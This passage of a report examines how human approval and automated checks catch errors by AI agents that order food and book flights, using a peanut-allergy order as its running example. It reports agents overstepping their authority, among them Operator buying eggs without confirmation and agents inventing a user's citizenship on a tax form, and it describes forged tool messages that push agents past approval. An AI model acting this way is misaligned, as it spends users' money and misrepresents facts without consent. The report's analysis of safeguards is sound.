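# Human approval and automated double-checking for AI agents that book travel and order food

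## What a form-filling agent does and where it can be stopped

A form-filling agent is an AI system that takes a plain-language request, fills in the fields on a website or in an ordering interface, and can submit them. People can use one to order dinner, book a flight or buy shoes. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions or gives instructions, an agent connects to a company's services, looks up prices and availability, and carries the request through its stages, according to Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026). Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, two general-purpose agents for everyday errands, launched in September 2026.

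An agent that submits forms can make mistakes in them. There are two main ways to catch a mistake before the form is submitted: a person reviews and approves the order, or an automated check compares the order with what the person needs. These methods miss different mistakes and take different amounts of effort, so the choice between them depends on the order, and mainly on what happens if it is wrong.

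### One order from request to confirmation

A user with a peanut allergy might ask an agent to order dinner for two for under $40. The agent first gathers the facts it needs. The request gives the number of people and the budget. The address and payment card are in the user's account with the delivery service, and the allergy may be in a saved profile, in an old conversation, or nowhere the agent looks. Booking a flight requires more information. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* lists saved payment methods, passenger details and loyalty accounts among the things an agent may have access to when it books.

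Next the agent chooses an item. It searches the restaurants that deliver to the address, compares menus and prices, and puts two portions of satay noodles in the basket for $34 including delivery. The dish suits the party and the budget. Satay sauce is usually made with ground peanuts, but the word "peanut" may not appear in the dish's name.

Then the agent fills in the quantity, address, delivery time and card, and perhaps a note to the kitchen. Some agents do this on the web page, reading the text and clicking the buttons as a person would. Others send the values through an interface that the company provides for outside software, and Expansión reports that Uber has developer tools for such connections. Up to this point a mistake is easy to undo, because the user or the agent can still empty the basket.

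The commit step is the action that takes effect in the world and is hard to undo, such as pressing "place order" or "pay". The service then charges the card, and the restaurant starts to cook. Finally, the service sends a confirmation with the order number, dishes and price, which the agent passes on to the user.

Reading the confirmation is a poor substitute for checking the order before the agent places it, but how much worse it is depends on the harm. Someone who spots "satay" in the confirmation has probably lost $34 but has not yet eaten anything. A traveller who spots the wrong date on a non-refundable ticket has already lost the fare.

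### Where the two checks sit

Human approval is a pause before the commit step in which a person sees the pending action and accepts, changes or rejects it. In the dinner order, the agent stops after filling the basket and shows the user a summary: two satay noodles, $34, the home address, delivery at seven. The user can press "yes", swap the dish or drop the order. This prevents the allergic reaction only if the user notices the word "satay" and knows what it means.

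A verification loop is an automated check of the filled form that can send it back for correction, block it or refer it to a person. It also runs before the commit step. For the same basket, the loop compares the order with a list of the user's needs and finds that it has two portions and is under $40, as required, but that the dish conflicts with the need to avoid peanuts. The loop then returns the order to the agent with the reason, the agent picks something else, and the check runs again on the new basket. The check will miss the conflict if the allergy isn't on the list or if it has no way to connect satay with peanuts.

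A designer who wants both automated checking and user approval would normally put the checking loop first. The user then sees the order after the software has corrected the errors it can find, and whatever the user approves goes to the restaurant unchanged. If approval came first, the loop might swap a dish afterward, and the restaurant would receive an order the user hadn't approved.

Permission in advance is a looser arrangement. According to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus can track a product's price and buy it when the price reaches a level the customer has set. The customer has agreed to a rule and may never look at the particular order. Little can go wrong when the product and price are known. But a standing instruction to "order dinner on Fridays" leaves the choice of dish to the agent, which could order something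 with peanuts for a customer who is allergic to them.

### What makes a mistake worth catching

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of wrong orders it stops, and the number of false alarms is how many correct orders it stops or questions. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 orders and 20 of them are wrong. A check that stops 15 of the 20 has a catch rate of 75%. If it also questions 49 of the 980 correct orders, about three in four of its interruptions are false alarms. Neither number means much alone, because a check that stopped every order would have a perfect catch rate but would also block all 980 correct orders.

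The value of catching an error depends on how much harm it would do and whether anyone can undo it, until when, and at what price. A wrong pizza topping wastes a few dollars and irritates the eater, who can pick it off or ask for a refund. A non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can cost hundreds of dollars, and once the sale is final the only remedy may be to buy another. Someone else can still cover that loss. American Express has announced that it will cover eligible cardholders for charges that arise from an agent's error, according to CBS News. An allergic reaction is more serious because it can kill, and a refund can't undo it.

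The harm from a wrong order depends on the person as much as on the item. Satay noodles are a good dinner for most people, so a check that covers only whether the form is complete and the price plausible will pass them. The check also needs information about the person eating, such as a peanut allergy.

An agent can also make a large mistake when buying something that isn't dangerous. CBS News, drawing on the New York Times, reports that Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. The agent did what its user asked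 but missed a limit that any human assistant would have checked before agreeing to the fee. A pause at the commit step, with the price on the screen, would very likely have prevented the mistake.

### How much people use these agents

Form-filling agents do very little so far. Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told analysts on November 4, 2026 that agents had booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries combined, or roughly one order in 635,000. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports these figures along with similar ones from other companies. Krishnamurthy gave them on the third-quarter results call, although the week fell after the quarter ended on September 30. The total is plausible because Uber (2026) reported 4.1 billion trips for the third quarter, a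 little over 300 million a week.

DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total" there. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number that come through the agents Muse and Instinct "very non-material".

These are the companies' own counts, and all three are building their own AI tools, so they have some reason to play down outside agents. The counts may also be too low. An agent that works through an ordinary web page can be hard to tell from a person, and Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* notes that personal agents such as Muse do not publish an identifying name that a website could list in its rules for automated visitors. But even if Uber had missed 99 agent orders for every one it counted, the share would be below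 one in 6,000.

Part of the explanation is that ordering by hand is already quick. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, put the median time at 50 seconds for a ride and 90 seconds for an Uber Eats order. Chesky's explanation for travel is that people enjoy the planning and do not want to hand it over. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, a customer-service software company, told Osmonbekov that shoppers do not yet trust agents to choose for them or to handle their card details.

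If the agent saves only Khosrowshahi's 90 seconds, any check that involves the user must be quick. A user who spends a minute reading the summary loses most of the benefit. An automated check takes none of the user's time unless it flags a problem, which is much of its appeal for small orders.

Low use also limits what anyone can learn from real orders. If 2% of those 500 deliveries had been wrong (again an invented figure), there would have been ten errors that week, and perhaps none would have involved an allergy. At that volume, a rare but serious error could go unseen for months, so evidence on how often agents make such errors, and how often a check stops them, has to come mostly from deliberate tests.

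AI assistance that stops before the purchase may be much more common than these figures suggest. Uber Eats's Cart Assistance feature fills a grocery basket from a photo of a shopping list or a screenshot of a recipe, and Khosrowshahi said the resulting baskets are about twice the average size. Ask DoorDash builds grocery lists in a similar way. In travel, Dohop (2026), an Icelandic company that sells booking technology to airlines, cites Phocuswright research finding that 33% of US travellers had used generative AI to research trips in 2026, five times the share in 2024. Many people already let an AI system find or gather things for them, but few let it complete the purchase.

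### What United and Southwest allow

Companies that take the orders also help decide where an agent must stop. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* that it would keep unauthorized personal agents off its website and app and bar them from booking through travel agencies and aggregators. One main reason was that customers who share their login details with an agent expose sensitive information, and the agent may then make unintended purchases, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. The other was that automated actions might break federal aviation rules. United gives the example of check-in, where a human must acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

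The check-in example shows a general limit of automated checking. A verification loop can compare the date on a form with the date the traveller asked for, but it cannot check what is in a suitcase. An agent that ticks the box about the suitcase's contents makes a declaration on behalf of someone who may never have read it.

Search Engine Journal reports that United's restrictions on AI agents apply even when a person supervises or approves what the agent does. The restrictions appear in both the website terms and the contract of carriage, the agreement that comes with a ticket. United says it will cancel bookings made by such agents without notice, except those made before November 11. A traveller could therefore check every field, approve a faultless booking and still lose the seat. People may still use AI to research a trip if the tool stays off United's site and app, but Islands' *One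 Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that a human must make the final booking. Anyone building a verification loop also needs to check whether the seller accepts orders from agents.

United may have had both commercial and safety reasons for the ban, so the ban is not evidence that agents often book the wrong flight. According to Travel Noire, The Wall Street Journal reported that United had detected relatively few agent reservations, and United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said at an event in Chicago that he did not want "to create another middleman". Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, made a similar point in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, and added that searches by large numbers of bots cost an airline money. United has not published figures on agents' errors that would show how much safety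 mattered in its decision.

On October 6, Southwest Airlines (2026) launched a plugin for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with which travellers can "discover and shop for" its flights. The plugin lets them look up times and fares and compare trips, but Travel Noire reports that they complete the purchase on Southwest's own website. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* overstates what the plugin does when it describes users booking flights with ChatGPT. Dohop's plugin, announced on November 24, works the same way as Southwest's, with a link from the chosen itinerary to the airline's checkout.

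The two airlines disagree about who may search their flights, but for now both leave the final purchase step to the customer. A customer who pays on the airline's own page also has a small advantage over one who approves an agent's summary, because the page shows the date of the flight the airline is about to sell.

Other companies have set different limits. Amazon has blocked Muse while Walmart has partnered with it, according to CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*, and Travel Noire reports that Delta and American have made some allowances for AI-assisted transactions. These limits may also change. Southwest describes its plugin as the first step in a phased approach to booking, and Dohop says its own plugin lays the foundation for an assistant that could complete the booking itself. An airline that lets an assistant complete bookings will need another way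 to make sure that a person or a program has checked the date.

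## How an allergy goes missing between the request and the order

The peanut allergy that should rule out the satay noodles can be missed at five points between the user's request and the meal. The agent may never receive it, or may have it and order the dish anyway. The allergy may be in a note that nobody at the restaurant reads. The menu may list the wrong allergens, or none. The kitchen may put peanuts in a dish whose menu entry doesn't list them. Travel bookings can go wrong in similar ways.

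### The agent never gets the fact

Sometimes the user doesn't mention the allergy. An agent with no allergy on file can ask about allergies or assume there are none. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how agents' stored experience can mislead them, lists this assumption among its food risks. In its example, a user is hosting dinner for coworkers, none of whom mentioned a dietary restriction, and the agent gives no warning about allergens.

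Agents are poor at noticing when they need to ask the user something, even a question as short as "Any allergies?" *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on food delivery, in-store purchases and travel bookings for 56 invented users, who had more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Claude models averaged 46.0% on the ordinary personalised tasks but 27.4% on tasks where they first had to ask the user for a missing fact or look it up. DeepSeek's models fell from 44.1% to 27.8%.

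An agent that doesn't ask about missing details has to guess them. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a test of whether agents pursue a goal when the circumstances should make them stop. It has 90 computer tasks: 30 with missing or ambiguous details, 30 in which a harmless-looking instruction becomes harmful in context, and 30 with contradictory or impossible goals. In one task, an international student asks for a tax form that minimizes the tax, and the agent claims citizenship and a disability that the student never mentioned.

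Across nine models, agents set out to do the wrong thing in 80.8% of the tasks and completed it in 41.3%. In tasks with missing details, they did so in 74.0% and 42.6%. Telling agents to consider safety and context lowered the 80.8% rate to 65.2%, and telling them to reflect before acting lowered it to 61.4%. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates describe hard cases, not ordinary use. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer the newest.

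The same kind of guess can put the wrong airport on a ticket. A user who asks for a flight to Portland may mean Oregon or Maine, and an agent that picks one without asking can fill in every field of the booking and still send the traveller to the wrong side of the country.

In other cases the user did mention the allergy, but weeks ago and in another conversation. An assistant that runs on a phone may keep the conversation in a working store called the key-value cache, which grows with every exchange. When space runs short, the software uses a rule to decide which parts of the cache to discard. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rules on 100 invented conversations. In each one, the user made everyday requests and mentioned in passing two important facts, such as a drug allergy, a medication or a food to avoid. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B,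 recalled 97% of these facts at the end with the full cache, but only 0% to 1% with a fifth of it.

The health fact is lost mostly for lack of room. A conversation filled about 161 blocks of cache, and keeping a fifth of them left 32. The software reserved about 25 of those for the opening and the latest exchanges, which left roughly seven for everything else. Even the best rule ranked the health fact's blocks between 16th and 59th in importance, too low to fit. Keeping 60% of the cache raised recall to 80%, and keeping 80% raised it to 96.5%, but at that point the phone was saving little memory.

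In 99% of these failures the model asked the user for the fact again, which is a safe response. However, each test ended with a question that needed the missing fact. A request for dinner for two under $40 doesn't remind the agent to check for an allergy, so it may not notice that anything is missing.

Other assistants store facts about the user in a separate database. When a request arrives, the software picks the stored notes that most resemble it in wording or topic and shows only those to the model. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the connection between note and request depends on general knowledge instead. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons usually contain almond flour, but neither the allergy note nor the request mentions almonds, so the software may not retrieve the note.

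The test has 125 tasks like this. Six memory systems repeated the stored facts up to 100% of the time when asked directly, but applied them to the indirect requests at most 14.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues put the fact directly in front of the same language model, it handled 84.0% of the requests correctly. The model usually had the information about the almonds but not about the allergy. A user therefore can't test an assistant by asking, "What am I allergic to?" A correct answer shows that the database holds the allergy, but not that the agent will receive that information when it places an order.

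Li and colleagues made these tasks deliberately hard by discarding 700 of their 1,000 candidates because the stored fact too obviously resembled the request. "Peanut" and "satay" probably appear together often enough for a search to do better at connecting them. But an agent that searches its notes only when the request arrives has little more than the word "dinner" to search with, because it hasn't chosen a dish yet. A short profile kept in the model's context at all times raised the score to 68.8%, which makes a profile a better place for a serious allergy than a searchable history.

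Newer models still lose facts this way. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96.3% of questions correctly when it was given the right memories, but 70.4% when it had to build and search its own collection of memories. The questions cover users' facts and working habits in general, so the gap doesn't measure how often a model loses an allergy.

An agent can also miss an allergy because of how the user mentioned it, even when the software discards nothing. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) gave Claude 4.6 Sonnet each invented user's whole history. It recalled 99.3% of the preferences users had stated outright, but only 49.0% of those that came up incidentally, for example in an email the user wanted polished. People who want an agent to remember an allergy are therefore better off stating it plainly.

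### The agent has the fact and orders the dish anyway

An assistant can recall a user's preference and still fail to act on it. Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns of a user's peanut allergy from an email and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, each in two ways. One test asked about the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other described a situation in which the preference should change the answer, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Across systems, this rate was lowest for health preferences.

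To find out why, Feng and colleagues took 722 cases in which one memory system, Mem0, had passed the direct question but failed the practical one, and gave the model, GPT-4o-mini, progressively more help. In 31% of cases, the model succeeded once it had the original conversation, which the search had failed to find. In another 53%, it succeeded only when the researchers spelled out the preference. In the remaining 16%, it ignored even a plain statement of the preference. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the proportions may differ today. Still, the result suggests that attaching a line such as "This user has a peanut allergy" to every food order would prevent many of these mistakes, though not all.

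In other tests, agents also failed to use information they had, though the rates varied widely. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents ignored the correct fact 45% to 53% of the time, even though they had been given it. These agents used software tools, and a fact might be a customer number or an agreed refund. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a memory system called Letta correctly answered 60 of 87 safety-critical patient queries (69%), but the queries came from only five patient samples.

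The delivery and travel tasks in Chen and colleagues' test are closer to form-filling. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 50.3% with the user's full history available, and it succeeded on all four attempts for only 33.7% of tasks. Its average fell to 45.4% when one memory system replaced the full history, and to 43.0% with another. Even with a correct list of the user's preferences, Claude models averaged only 51.2% and DeepSeek's 52.7%. These scores date from May 2026, and later models may do better.

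### A valid form with the wrong order in it

Memory makes these tests hard to interpret because an agent can fail in several places. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by putting everything the agent needed to know about the customer in a single message. The model turned the message into a record in JSON, a text format that ordering software can read. A template called a schema specifies which fields the record must have and what kind of value goes in each. AI providers can force a model's output to fit the schema, which prevents errors such as a word where a number belongs. Li measured how often records that fit the schema also had the order right.

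The test, OrderBench, has 300 orders, 30 in each of ten categories, for an invented restaurant with seven menu items. Some orders are simple, while others leave out an ingredient, change only one of two dishes, conflict with an allergy or ask for something the restaurant doesn't sell. The correct response may be to accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it on safety grounds. Four open models, whose weights anyone can download, processed every order twice, for 2,400 calls. One run only described the schema in the instructions, and the other enforced it.

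Li counts an order as exactly correct only if every detail is right, including the record of any allergy, so leaving out even a default size is an error. A more serious error is an unsafe acceptance, in which the model accepts an order that conflicts with an allergy or diet, or that includes an item or change the restaurant doesn't offer.

| Model | Valid structure, schema described / enforced | Exactly correct, described / enforced | Unsafe acceptance, described / enforced |
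|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0.0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

With the schema enforced, all four models produced a valid record every time, but many of the records still contained the wrong order. Enforcement lowered unsafe acceptances by 5.0 percentage points for Llama and 3.3 for Gemma, but made no clear difference for the other two models.

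Most unsafe acceptances came from a few kinds of order. With the schema enforced, the models together accepted 51.7% of orders for unavailable items, 40.8% of orders with unavailable changes, 35.8% of orders that conflicted with an allergy and 25.8% of orders that conflicted with a diet. They also unsafely accepted 6.7% of orders that had an allergen-safe version. The other five categories, including simple orders and changes of quantity, had no unsafe acceptances.

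In one example, a customer mentions a peanut allergy and asks for satay noodles, and Gemma accepts the order in a valid record. Qwen makes a similar mistake when a customer rules out dairy and then asks for cheese sauce on the fries.

The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma, the smallest, made nearly two-thirds of all the unsafe acceptances under the enforced schema, while GPT-OSS made none. GPT-OSS still got only 37% of the dietary conflicts exactly right. Since it almost always chose correctly between accepting, asking and rejecting, most of its errors must be elsewhere in the record, probably in how it wrote down the dietary need. Such errors are less dangerous than accepting an unsafe order, but they could matter if a later check relies on the record for what the customer can't eat.

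OrderBench, which Li published as a preprint, is a synthetic test with one message per order. It covers only open models, and half of its categories give the model a chance to accept an unsafe order. The 35.8% therefore does not estimate how often delivery agents order allergens for real customers. The test shows that a check of the form's structure can pass a dangerous order, and Li recommends a separate check against the menu that stops any order it cannot clear. Li also cites an older test of longer exchanges, τ-bench, in which even strong agents dealt inconsistently with simulated customers and company rules.

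A travel form can also be valid but wrong. Suppose a traveller says her plans may change, and the agent buys the cheapest ticket, which is non-refundable. The date, airport codes and card number are all valid, but the fare is unsuitable for someone whose plans may change.

### A note that the restaurant does not read

Even an agent that takes account of the allergy may keep the satay noodles in the basket and type "peanut allergy, no peanuts please" in the special instructions box. The user's safety then depends on someone in the kitchen seeing the note, understanding it and being able to act on it. If the cook made the sauce with peanuts that morning, it may be too late to leave them out. The service may still charge the card and confirm the order. If the confirmation repeats the note, the service has stored it, but a cook may not have read it.

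Hospitals have also lost track of allergies with no AI involved. *Over Not So Easy* (Cucina, 2006) describes a 62-year-old woman with severe liver disease who told staff on admission that she was allergic to eggs and insisted that they document it, because "scrambled eggs almost killed me." Staff put the allergy on her chart and her wristband. On the second morning she began to wheeze and her oxygen level dropped, and a clinician noticed a half-eaten plate of bacon and eggs by the bed. She recovered quickly with treatment.

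The patient had reported the allergy and the staff had recorded it, but the information didn't reach the people who prepared the breakfast. Her diet order at the time was for a "low-salt diet". Cucina did not know how that hospital passed allergies to its kitchen, so it is unclear exactly where the information was lost. The patient could have caught the mistake herself, but her illness had left her slightly disoriented, and she didn't remember eating the eggs. This is one case from twenty years ago, and restaurants work differently from hospitals. But several people also handle a delivery order, and the restaurant may know less about the customer than the hospital did about the patient.

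Cucina suggested recording the allergy in a form the food-service software can use. When staff choose "eggs" from a standard list, the software can remove egg dishes from the patient's menu, and the restriction still applies when the diet order changes. A free-text note protects the patient only if somebody reads it. The agent placing the dinner order should therefore choose a dish without peanuts and use the note only as an extra precaution.

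Travellers face a similar problem when they type a request for a wheelchair into a travel agency's comment box. If the agency doesn't pass the request on, nobody will be waiting at the gate with one.

### Menu data that are missing or wrong

A careful agent can also fail because the menu is incomplete. OrderBench's invented menu lists the allergens in each item, but a real menu may leave them out. A program that treats a blank allergen field as "contains no allergens" will approve the satay noodles, whereas one that treats it as "unknown" will stop or ask. The agent can't always guess the missing allergens because, as Cucina points out, prepared food can have many ingredients and the allergen may not be an obvious one.

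False information is harder to deal with than missing information. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recognises a user's allergy but orders a product containing the allergen after reading product information that an attacker has altered. The paper counts this as a safety failure. Its test covers 15 safety rules in food delivery, in-store purchases and travel booking, and uses five kinds of attack, such as false text in a product description or a forged message from the ordering software. The test has 750 tasks, 50 for each kind of attack in each setting. A language model judged whether the agent had broken the rule, and two people checked each judgement.

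Seven agents broke the rules in 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the agent. These rates cover all 15 rules and come from deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an agent would order an allergen in normal use. In the delivery tasks, false information in the agent's surroundings, such as a product description, succeeded 11.1% of the time on average, and a reminder of the safety rules cut that to 4.4%. Forged messages made to look as if they came from the software's own tools still succeeded 45.3% of the time after the reminder. Some of these messages led an agent to place an order without the user's confirmation, so they can also bypass human approval.

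When a restaurant mislabels a dish by accident, the label won't contain instructions designed to manipulate an agent, but an agent that relies on it has no more reason to doubt it than a forged label. To catch the mistake, the agent would need another source, such as a typical recipe for the dish or a call to the restaurant.

In travel, the faulty data may be in the user's own account. If the user's name is "Liz Moore" in a saved profile but "Elizabeth Moore" on the passport, the agent will copy the wrong name onto the ticket. An automated check that compares the ticket with the profile will miss the error because the two match.

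### A change in the kitchen

Even a correct order from an accurate menu can arrive with peanuts in it. The cook may run out of one sauce and use another, or fry the noodles in a pan that has just held satay. Both happen after the agent places the order, so a human approver or an automated check can only estimate how likely the kitchen is to make such a mistake.

An agent that relies on past orders could easily misjudge the risk of cross-contamination. *MemEvoBench* includes cases in which an agent comes to treat cross-contamination as normal because its memory contains only occasions when no one was harmed. Even after ten orders without a reaction, the next meal from a kitchen that cooks with peanuts may not be safe. Avoiding the ingredient is more reliable, and Cucina notes that some hospitals and airlines have stopped using peanuts for this reason. For someone with a severe peanut allergy,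 the equivalent is to order from a restaurant that doesn't cook with peanuts, so the choice of restaurant matters more than the choice of dish.

The closest equivalent in travel is when an airline reschedules a flight after the traveller has booked it, causing them to miss a connection. The airline usually announces the change, but a diner may not find out about the new sauce until they eat it.

### What each check could see

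The table shows what an approver and a verifier could see before the commit step if each used all the information available to it.

| Failure | Travel counterpart | What an approver could see | What a verifier could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never gets the allergy | The user says "Portland" and the agent picks the wrong one | The conflict, if the approver has the allergy or knows about it, and knows that satay contains peanuts | The conflict, if it has its own record of the allergy; otherwise only that the allergy field is blank |
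| The agent has the allergy but doesn't apply it | A non-refundable fare for someone whose plans may change | The dish or fare, if the summary shows it clearly | The conflict, if it compares the order with the user's needs and not just with the schema |
| The allergy is in a note that nobody reads | A request for assistance that never reaches the airline | The note, but not whether anyone will read it | That the order relies on a note and that the restaurant has not replied |
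| The menu's allergen data are missing or wrong | A saved name that differs from the passport | An error the approver can recognise from experience, such as satay labelled peanut-free | Missing data; wrong data only if it has a second source |
| The kitchen changes or contaminates the dish | A schedule change after booking | Only the general risk, from what the approver knows of the restaurant | Only the general risk, if the restaurant publishes how it handles allergens |

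## What a person's approval catches, and what it costs

An approver who has all the relevant facts can stop the satay noodle order only if the agent pauses to ask, the approver spots the problem in the summary, and the order then gets changed. Approval can fail at any of these steps, and OpenAI's published figures mostly cover the first, whether the agent asks.

### Four steps that all have to work

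Approval stops a wrong order when all of the following happen:

1. The agent asks before the commit step.
2. The screen shows the fact that reveals the error.
3. The person notices the error.
4. The correction reaches the order.

Each step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the catch rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

catch rate = P(agent asks) × P(screen shows the error, if the agent asks) × P(person notices, if the screen shows it) × P(correction goes through, if the person notices)

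All four probabilities apply to wrong orders. Suppose an agent prepares 100 wrong orders and asks for approval on 98. The summary shows the problem in 70% of those, or about 69 orders. Users notice the problem in 80% of those 69, or about 55, and 95% of their corrections go through. Approval therefore stops about 52 of the 100 wrong orders, even though three of the four steps work at least 80% of the time.

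In this example the screen is the weakest step, so improving it helps most. The catch rate would rise only to 53% if the agent asked every time, but to 71% if the screen's summary showed the problem in 95% of cases.

The last three percentages are invented. The first is close to what OpenAI has reported for purchases in general, but the share could be lower for wrong purchases. An agent that has misunderstood what the user wants may also have misunderstood whether the user wants to buy anything.

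### How often agents ask

Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, was an early form-filling agent. It read screenshots of web pages and clicked on the pages to order groceries or book tables. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery. Five such errors in 100 tasks are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and the model is long out of date.

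OpenAI's main remedy was to train the agent to ask for approval before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked, on average, in 92% of the cases that needed approval. OpenAI also claims that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but it does not explain in the system card how it measured this.

Recall measures only how often the agent asks for confirmation. If the agent asks 92% of the time and confirmations stop 90% of harmful mistakes, the other three steps must together succeed about 98% of the time. Users would have to catch almost every error, and the recall test doesn't measure whether they do.

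OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes requests instead of relying on a person's approval. The agent refused 94% of such requests on an artificial test set.

OpenAI has since published confirmation figures for several newer systems. When it moved Operator to o3, OpenAI reported that the agent asked for confirmation 94% of the time overall and before every financial transaction in the test. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the agent that combined Operator with a research tool. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give separate scores for financial transactions, high-stakes communication and general confirmation.

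| Agent or model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | Overall or general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | – | – | 92% |
| Operator on o3, 2025 | 100% | – | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, July 2026 | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 100% | 99% | 93% |

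The figures in the last column have barely changed in 18 months, though small differences between them mean little. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI gives Operator 90.8% and Operator on o3 92.1%, both lower than the figures it first published. It also calls the ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the failures recorded in the test were not real.

Purchases are the category that matters most for ordering food and booking flights, and the agents almost always ask before buying. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra's 98% score would mean one unapproved purchase in 50, but OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it tested, so the drop from 100% may be due to chance. OpenAI also ran these tests on its own models.

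An agent could score 100% by asking before every click, but its users would soon stop reading the questions. A buyer judging an agent's confirmations would therefore also need to know how often it asks unnecessarily.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different measure, how often models make transactions the user has not authorised. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, using realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Each model was tested with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to stop and ask. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, close to the 6.8% that the newer GPT-6 Astra had without it. Astra's own rate fell to 4.3% with the policy, and the rates of the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, fell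 from 24.6% and 33.5% to 4.6% and 5.3%.

Since the policy is text, it can also differ between apps. OpenAI supplies it in ChatGPT but lets developers building on GPT-5.5 customize it. Two delivery apps could therefore run the same model, with one pausing before every order and the other only before orders above $100. OpenAI's scores would not show this difference.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes what happened when an agent didn't ask him first. He had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there.

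Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. It went quiet, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip and priority, delivery, service and bag fees, for a total of $31.43.

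Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including purchases. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

The egg order is one case from an early product, but it shows how an agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval can get that decision wrong for the same reason that it gets the order wrong. Fowler had asked for a search. If Operator mistook the search for an order, it may also have taken his request as permission to buy, though neither Fowler nor OpenAI established why it bought the eggs.

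### A separate model that decides when to ask

One way to reduce that dependence is to take the decision away from the agent. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype with an action guard, a component that examines each action before the agent carries it out.

The developer first labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the guard requires the user's approval. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the action goes ahead. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so the guard passes the proposed click to a second language model, which decides whether the user needs to approve it.

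In the satay order, the agent can scroll through the menu without approval. "Add to basket" and "place order" are both button clicks, so the second model has to distinguish between them. If it mistakes "place order" for a harmless click, the order goes through without approval. A developer can remove this risk on known sites by labelling the order button as always irreversible. A payment service that blocks any charge the user hasn't approved would be a stronger safeguard.

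The guard only decides whether a person should review an action. It doesn't check the noodles against the allergy, so it can work perfectly and still put a dangerous order in front of a user who approves it.

### What the screen leaves out

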